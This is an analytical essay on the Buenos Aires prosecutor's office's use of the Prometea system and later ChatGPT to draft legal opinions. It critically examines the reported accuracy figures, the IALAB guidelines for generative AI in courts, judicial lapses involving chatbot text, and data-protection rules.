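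The Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which hears cases against states in the Americas, seems to have used Prometea for longer, as the OECD still listed the court as a user in 2022. Corvalán reports that Prometea can prepare more than 100 official notifications there in under two minutes, in the court's four languages, and that it cuts the time to draft a resolution from at least an hour to four minutes. It can also search the court's earlier judgments. None of these tasks requires predicting who should win, so mistakes are easier to spot and usually do less harm.

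Some descriptions of Prometea's reach are much broader. Apolitical repeats Corvalán's statement that more than 60 bodies have worked with it, including the United Nations and the University of Oxford. The 2020 article lists both among organisations that his team had presented Prometea to or collaborated with, so they were not necessarily users.

### The traffic-accident study

The most detailed published test of Prometea used judgments on traffic accidents. An injured person who sues a driver has to show that the driver caused the harm. The claim can fail if something else broke the chain of causation, such as the victim's own fault, the act of a third party or an unforeseeable event. Corvalán's team trained Prometea on 400 first-instance judgments to detect whether the chain was broken. Lawyers grouped a sample of judgments by the facts of the accident, programmers turned the groups into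 patterns, and they worked together to refine the keywords.

The program's input was a finished judgment, which would normally state the judge's decision on causation. Most of the "prediction" therefore consisted of finding an answer already in the text, which is much easier than predicting the result from the evidence. The program could still help an appeal judge check whether a ruling departs from similar ones.

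Corvalán also reports how often the chain was unbroken, which makes it possible to compare Prometea with a program that always answers "unbroken".

| Test | Prometea | Always answering "unbroken" |
|---|---|---|
| First test | 81.4% | 84.8% on all 400 judgments |
| After keyword refinement | 83 of 86 (96.5%) | 70.9%, if the 86 were typical of the Province |
| Live test | 17 of 18 (94.4%) | at least 15 of the 16 traffic cases |
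| City judgments | 73.3% of 258 | 90.7%, if the 258 were typical of the City |

The City result is the worst. A 90.7% share would mean that the chain was unbroken in 234 of the 258 cases and broken in 24. Prometea got 189 right, 45 fewer than it would have by always answering "unbroken". At most 24 of its 69 mistakes could have been broken chains that it missed, so in at least 45 cases it failed to recognise an unbroken chain. A judge who relied on those answers could have denied compensation to people who were entitled to it.

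Corvalán considers 73.3% a very positive result because, he writes, the team had not trained Prometea on City judgments. This seems to conflict with his statement that the 400 training judgments came mainly from the City and one district of the Province. He expects the score to pass 90% after training, but a program that always answered "unbroken" would score about the same. Such a program would never find a broken chain, so overall accuracy is not a complete measure. A lower score could be acceptable if Prometea found most of the broken chains, but Corvalán does not report how many it found.

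The result after refinement is much better. If the 86 cases were typical of the Province, about 25 of them had a broken chain, and with only three mistakes Prometea must have found at least 22. The article does not make clear whether the team kept the 86 cases out of training. It describes the first test as covering all the judgments, but the 81.4% score matches 70 correct answers out of 86 and no whole number out of 400. The team may have tested the same 86 cases before and after the refinement. If the lawyers looked at the 16 early mistakes while adjusting the keywords, the higher score mainly shows that they corrected most of them. The lower score in the City would fit that explanation, though it could also be because judges there word their rulings differently.

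The live test covered 18 real files, took four minutes and produced 17 correct results (94.4%). In 15 of these, Prometea found that the chain was unbroken. In the other two, it rightly referred files unrelated to traffic accidents to a person. The article's label for the one mistake is ambiguous, but on either reading Prometea did not correctly detect a broken chain in the test. Corvalán's conclusion still quotes the 94.4% as the result of using Prometea in the City, although he places the traffic pilot in the Province.

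### Who measured the results

Corvalán's team built Prometea, ran the traffic tests and published the scores. His own principle of the impartial validator would not allow one team to do all of this for a system that affects fundamental rights. Outside organisations have mostly repeated the office's figures or tallied Prometea's use. The OECD also reported doubts about whether Prometea's results are explainable, who is responsible for them and whether the training data is biased.

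The Inter-American Development Bank's report *PROMETEA* (2020) says that the time to prepare a public tender fell from 90 minutes to one minute, that housing cases that bring in a third party went from 190 days to 42, and that a step the English summary calls "requirement to trial" went from 167 days to 38. The Blavatnik School of Government takes the last figure to mean that cases requiring a trial now end in 38 days. It is more likely the time needed to draft a large batch of requests to send cases to trial, because a drafting program can do little about hearings or witnesses. Sources also differ on how long the work took before Prometea. Corvalán says that preparing the tender document by hand took two hours. None of these figures measure whether the drafts were correct.

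An outsider would have trouble checking that now. According to the Blavatnik School of Government, prosecutors must review Prometea's output but do not have to declare when they have used it, so nobody can identify the opinions that relied on it and compare them with the rest. Someone outside the project could have run a fair, inexpensive test by choosing a few hundred new files, asking prosecutors to write their opinions without seeing Prometea's proposals, and comparing those opinions with the proposals.

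### Why Prometea was hard to expand

Corvalán describes Prometea as easy to adapt, requiring little redesign of existing procedures and very little investment in staff. That may be true of its simpler functions, such as filling in notifications. Prediction is harder to extend, because the keywords that separate successful housing claims from unsuccessful ones are useless for a dispute over unpaid salary. For each new type of case, lawyers have to collect and group past rulings, identify the patterns, refine the keywords and test the result. They may have to repeat some of this work when the law changes or a court changes its approach.

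The traffic study suggests that Prometea can need new training in a different court even for the same type of case. Corvalán's remedy for the 73.3% result in the City was to repeat all three stages with local judgments. This effort can be worthwhile for housing subsidies, where the office repeatedly writes similar opinions, but it makes little sense for a dispute that comes up five times a year. Böhmer and colleagues report that extending Prometea to new categories required intensive retraining and adjustment, which raised doubts about how far it could grow. They also report that in 2024 its developers began replacing it with generative AI, including ChatGPT, for some tasks.

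## ChatGPT in the prosecutor's office: the argument for it and the objections

In May 2024, staff in Corvalán's office began uploading documents from public-employment pay cases to ChatGPT. Mendizabal reported in *Courts in Buenos Aires are using ChatGPT to draft rulings*, published by the news site Rest of World, that ChatGPT looks for patterns in the documents, proposes one of the office's templates and drafts the text. Prometea did the same job, but with ChatGPT nobody has to refine keywords before starting on a new type of case. The office had used ChatGPT in 20 cases by the time of the report, and its own studies found that drafting took about ten minutes instead of an hour. Corvalán said that professionals were no longer the main characters and had "become editors."

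The prosecutor's office drafts legal opinions, not rulings, so the headline is wrong. Cohen (2024), in *ChatGPT enters Buenos Aires courts in legal tech push*, makes the same mistake by calling the drafts preliminary rulings.

Saving 50 minutes on each of twenty cases comes to about 17 hours. If the office had saved the same time on each of its 336 public-employment opinions in 2024, it would have gained 280 hours, or seven weeks of one person's time. That is an upper limit, since some of those cases concerned dismissals, not pay. It is also unclear whether the ten minutes include reading the file to check the draft.

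By September 2025, Corvalán was much less impressed. According to the minutes, Comité IA's *Acta reunion del Comite IA 24 de septiembre* (2025), he told the City judiciary's AI committee that generative AI was not working well for prediction in similar cases. He said it made so many errors and invented so much that editing took longer than doing the work by hand, and that Prometea worked better than ChatGPT.

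This is hard to reconcile with the ten-minute figure, because repetitive pay claims are the kind of similar cases he meant. The first 20 may have been easy, or the early measurements may have left out careful checking. The later remark deserves more weight, since Corvalán had more experience by then and was criticising a tool he had promoted.

It is unclear whether the office still drafts opinions with ChatGPT in 2026. In November 2024, Cohen said the office was gradually replacing Prometea, which it still used for sensitive cases involving gender and domestic violence. The City's 2026 budget proposal, Ministerio de Hacienda y Finanzas' *Ministerio Público* (2025), includes a plan for prosecutors to adopt AI tools for judicial work but does not name any. The office's AI tender, Ministerio Público Fiscal de la Ciudad Autónoma de Buenos Aires' *Disposición OAF 32/2026* (2026), is for a platform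 that gives its systems access to AI models. The tender requires only one use, a chatbot to sort citizens' complaints, which has little to do with Corvalán's opinions.

### The IALAB guidelines

Before his office began this kind of work, Corvalán directed IALAB's late 2023 guidelines for it with Mariana Sánchez Caparrós and Sebastián Chumbita. The guidelines start from five postulates. Staff need continuous training, and they should use the tools in ways that reduce the known risks. They must understand the models' limitations, including invented facts and prejudices absorbed from training data. Each organisation should assess the likely impact in the field where it plans to use AI. Finally, a person must exercise control before and after the model runs, and nobody may delegate a decision to it.

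Every document the model produces is therefore a draft that someone who knows the subject has to review and edit. Organisations should decide in advance who is responsible for wrong or harmful content, and users should learn to remove or disguise personal data.

The guidelines also tell users not to use ChatGPT as a search engine, because its answers can be convincing but incomplete, outdated or false. Yet the list of possible uses given by Corvalán and his co-authors includes finding treaties, scholarship and case law. They probably mean that searching is acceptable if someone verifies the results, but a busy court clerk could easily read the list and miss the warning.

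The guidelines also allow ChatGPT to help weigh evidence and suggest ways to resolve a case. One sample instruction asks it to compare three witnesses' testimony for logical consistency. Another asks it to act as three experts who debate a problem and agree on a recommendation, which three more experts then attack. The guidelines warn that these models often fail at logical reasoning tasks. That warning fits the models of 2023 better than today's, but a judge who asks for a recommendation and then adopts it has still come close to delegating the decision, and nobody else can tell whether the judge would have reached the same view alone.

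### What the court trials measured

IALAB and JUFEJUS, the high courts' board, ran 29 tests with judges and officials from six provinces and the City of Buenos Aires. UBA-IALAB's *Resultados Preliminares del Programa Piloto de Uso Estratégico y Responsable* reports efficiency gains, apparently meaning time saved, of 77% for highly complex tasks, 38% for moderately complex ones and 28% for simple ones. In one test, the time needed to identify the complaints in a constitutional appeal fell from 25 minutes to two and a half.

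The complex tasks gained most, which is surprising because they should also take the longest to check. Two and a half minutes is not enough to read a long appeal and confirm that the model missed nothing.

The later pilot covered courts across the country, though it is sometimes associated with Mendoza, whose judiciary helped to organise it. Volunteers used ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot for their own work and recorded 2,845 interactions in spreadsheets. They rated each result from 1 to 5 for quality and for time saved.

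| Tool | Time | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 4.30 | 3.78 |
| Copilot | 3.81 | 3.63 |
| Gemini | 3.97 | 3.33 |
| Others | 4.02 | 3.79 |

Drafting made up 31% of the volunteers' interactions with the tools, analysis 17%, and searches for information, which the laboratory had advised against, 12%. The volunteers were happier with the speed than with the answers. They found mistakes in how the tools interpreted legal documents, and some said the time saved depended on how much checking a task needed.

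People who volunteer for an AI pilot are likely to be more enthusiastic about AI than their colleagues, and these volunteers assessed their own results. A better test would have had independent lawyers compare drafts written with and without AI, without knowing which was which. The pilot shows where court staff think AI helps, but not how often the drafts were right. It also tested ChatGPT 3.5, 4 and 4o, which are long out of date, so both the praise and the complaints carry less weight.

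### Does a signature make up for a black box?

Corvalán's 2017 conditions bar black boxes from uses that affect fundamental rights, and ChatGPT is a black box. Argentina's Constitution protects both fair pay and the job security of public employees, which would weaken any argument from him that pay claims matter less than liberty or health.

His best reply is that the prosecutor gives the advice, whatever produced the first draft. When a senior lawyer signs a junior colleague's work, nobody asks to trace the junior's reasoning. The claimant needs reasons that can be contested, and the signed opinion contains them. This reply fits the guidelines, which treat the model as an assistant and leave the decision to a person.

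This argument works for the legal reasoning, which is good or bad regardless of who wrote it, but less well for the choice of template. Suppose a nurse claims an unpaid bonus, and ChatGPT proposes the template for rejecting such claims. Its reasons may be correct for most nurses, but a document in her file makes her an exception. With Prometea, the reviewer could at least look at the keywords behind the match, but ChatGPT offers no such check. The signature is a safeguard only if the person signing has read the file and formed an independent view.

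A recent ruling in Chile raises a further doubt about whether a judge's signature vouches for the reasoning above it. In October 2026, a chamber of the Santiago appeals court signed a ruling in a debt case with the AI instructions still in it. According to La Prensa Austral's *Escándalo en tribunales* (2026), the instructions were to act as an appeals judge and write the reasoning for a ruling, with a choice in brackets between rejecting and upholding the appeal. This looks like a template in which a person chooses the outcome and the model writes the reasons. If so, the court respected the ban on delegating decisions, but the reasons it gave the parties may not have been the ones that led to the result.

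Human review can therefore satisfy the duty to give reasons, but the 2017 conditions exclude ChatGPT even where a person has the final word. To defend his office's use of ChatGPT, Corvalán would have to limit those conditions to systems whose results take effect without serious human review. That would be a sensible change, and something like it is already implicit in the guidelines.

### Can a hurried reviewer catch the errors?

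On 4 June 2025, a judge in Esquel, in the Patagonian province of Chubut, sentenced a man to two and a half years in prison and left a chatbot's phrase in the ruling. The appeal judges annulled the conviction and ordered a new trial before a different judge, according to Perfil's *Sentence overturned because a judge used a ChatGPT* (2025).

According to press coverage collected by the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, their reasons were that the judge had probably delegated the decision and had not documented the tool or what he used it for. Without that record, the parties could not check how much help he had received or follow his reasoning. The published summary of IALAB's guidelines doesn't mention a duty to tell the parties about AI use, so a court could follow the summary and still have this problem.

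Before joining the court, the judge had belonged to a team of prosecutors specialising in cybercrime, and he taught courses on digital evidence, according to a profile in the AI Incident Database. His background raises a difficulty for guidelines that rely heavily on training, because someone can know how these systems fail and still not read a draft to the end.

This lapse has happened more than once. Miranda Lozano (2026), in *Aquí tienes la parte considerativa y resolutiva*, found chatbot text in nine decisions from different Chilean courts. Nobody can calculate an error rate without knowing how many decisions involved AI. But a leftover chatbot phrase is about the easiest mistake to spot, and a reviewer who misses one would probably also miss a wrong date or an overlooked document.

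Argentine lawyers have made similar mistakes. Fernández, in *Argentine courts analyze AI use in legal documents*, describes three cases in which courts found false or inaccurate case law in lawyers' briefs. Marval's *Courts Warn About False Quotations Created with AI* (2025) reports that a court in General Roca noticed irregularities in both sides' filings in a dispute over a defective car. World Law Group's *Argentina's Leading Case on AI* quotes a judge who searched Buenos Aires Province's case-law database and online case system for rulings cited in an appeal and could not find them. A Santa Fe court admonished a lawyer over invented rulings and reported him to the Rosario bar association, according to Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Argentina AI Justice Atlas* (2025).

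In these cases, the lawyers who signed the briefs missed the errors, but the courts caught them. This is partly reassuring, because anyone can look up a citation. But a court has reason to be suspicious of a party's argument, and it is less likely to check a prosecutor's opinion for fabrications, because the prosecutor represents neither side. Templates should reduce the danger, since they already contain the usual citations, but they don't stop the model from misreading the facts.

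Corvalán answers that competent people must review and edit everything. His complaint to the AI committee suggests that reviewers in his office did find errors, as the guidelines require. But if thorough editing takes longer than writing without AI, the office has to choose between saving time and editing thoroughly. Better models may change this, and the office could check by planting known errors in some drafts and counting how many its reviewers catch.

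### Should adoption wait for data and governance?

Corvalán and his laboratory favour learning through use. The pilot was meant to teach court staff as well as evaluate the tools, and the laboratory's earlier tests had found that results depended heavily on the user's skill. Its voluntary guidelines, published in 2023, recommend experimenting with prompts and revising them. In keeping with this approach, the laboratory then ran its trials and left a model regulation for courts to the next phase.

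Böhmer and colleagues, in their 2026 working paper for CIPPEC, argue that courts should get their data and governance in order before they adopt AI widely. Corvalán partly agrees. He told the Organization of American States that an office should redesign its procedures and standardise its data before automating. Language models have made it easier to skip this preparation. Prometea could not work until lawyers had sorted the old rulings, whereas anyone can upload a disorganised file to ChatGPT and get a polished document back.

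Juan David Gutiérrez, a Colombian scholar of public policy, made a different criticism in a 2023 post for Verfassungsblog, a site on constitutional law. He argued that the language models of the time were not trustworthy enough for judges to rely on. One of his examples was María Victoria Quiñones, a Colombian magistrate who asked ChatGPT technical questions about how to hold a hearing in the metaverse. She copied her questions into the court order, so the parties, unlike those in Esquel, at least knew what she had asked.

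Judges elsewhere have used ChatGPT more casually. Tech Policy Press' *Judges and magistrates in Peru and Mexico have ChatGPT fever* quotes a Mexican electoral magistrate who asked ChatGPT who "the unnamable" was and got the answer Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. He then compared its explanations with the reasoning people expect from a court.

Gutiérrez's criticism applies mainly to judges who ask a model for information. Corvalán's staff give ChatGPT the case documents and the templates, which leaves it less to invent. But the criticism does apply to the searches that volunteers made in the national pilot, and to the part of the guidelines that lists finding case law as a use.

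The argument for learning by use is strongest for skills. A lawyer cannot learn to spot a model's typical mistakes from a manual, and the office discovered ChatGPT's weaknesses in similar cases by trying it. But the office could have learned the same thing from closed cases, where the right answer was already known and a mistake could not have harmed a claimant.

The argument is weakest on privacy, because nobody can take back a file after uploading it to an outside company. Lucas Barreiro, a data-protection lawyer, warned in Mendizabal's report that sharing sensitive information could have considerable legal consequences. Removing names and other details from a file takes time, and in the tests with the high courts this limited what staff could do, especially when a provider would not negotiate its privacy terms. An office needs rules on data before its first upload, even if it works out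 the best instructions later.

### Rules for prosecutors in 2025 and 2026

Prosecutors at the Ministerio Público de la provincia de Buenos Aires dealt with this problem by changing the tool. Their September 2025 policy sets out risks, principles and working rules for generative AI, and describes ChatIA as a web interface through which staff use AI models under the office's security controls. Like the IALAB guidelines, this approach is meant to protect confidentiality, but it relies less on each employee remembering to remove personal data.

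The national prosecutors came closer to the sequence that CIPPEC recommends. A resolution by the Ministerio Público Fiscal (2025) justified AI partly as a way to automate routine tasks and make better use of employees' professional abilities, which is also Corvalán's argument about staff. The office's AI programme had to identify needs and propose technical standards and ethical principles for buying, evaluating and using these systems. It then surveyed employees about what they know about AI, how they use it and how they see it, and the results were published in August 2026 as *Relevamiento institucional sobre inteligencia artificial*. The office's 2026 resolution cites the survey as a diagnosis of employees' knowledge and use of AI.

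These similarities do not show that Corvalán influenced either office, since advice to protect data and assess risks was common by 2025. The connection is more direct in the City, where he spoke at the judiciary's AI committee in September 2025. That December, the committee approved an updated manual of good practice for AI, including generative AI (Comité de Estandarización en Inteligencia Artificial, *Acta de la reunion del 10 de diciembre de 2025*, 2025). He had a chance to influence the manual, but the minutes do not credit him with any part of it.

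The 2026 tender from Corvalán's own institution combines stricter data rules with learning by use. The contractor must keep the information on infrastructure that complies with Argentine data law, and the prosecutors' office owns everything the contractor produces. The IT department wants to start with one real application, measure the results and add others later. But the tender allows only 15 days from the purchase order to a fully working complaints chatbot, which leaves little time for checks by the kind of impartial validator Corvalán proposed in 2017.

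The tender also requires "traceability", but only in the sense of a log of who used which model, how long the response took and how much computing it consumed. Such a log would not show why the model put someone's complaint in one category instead of another.
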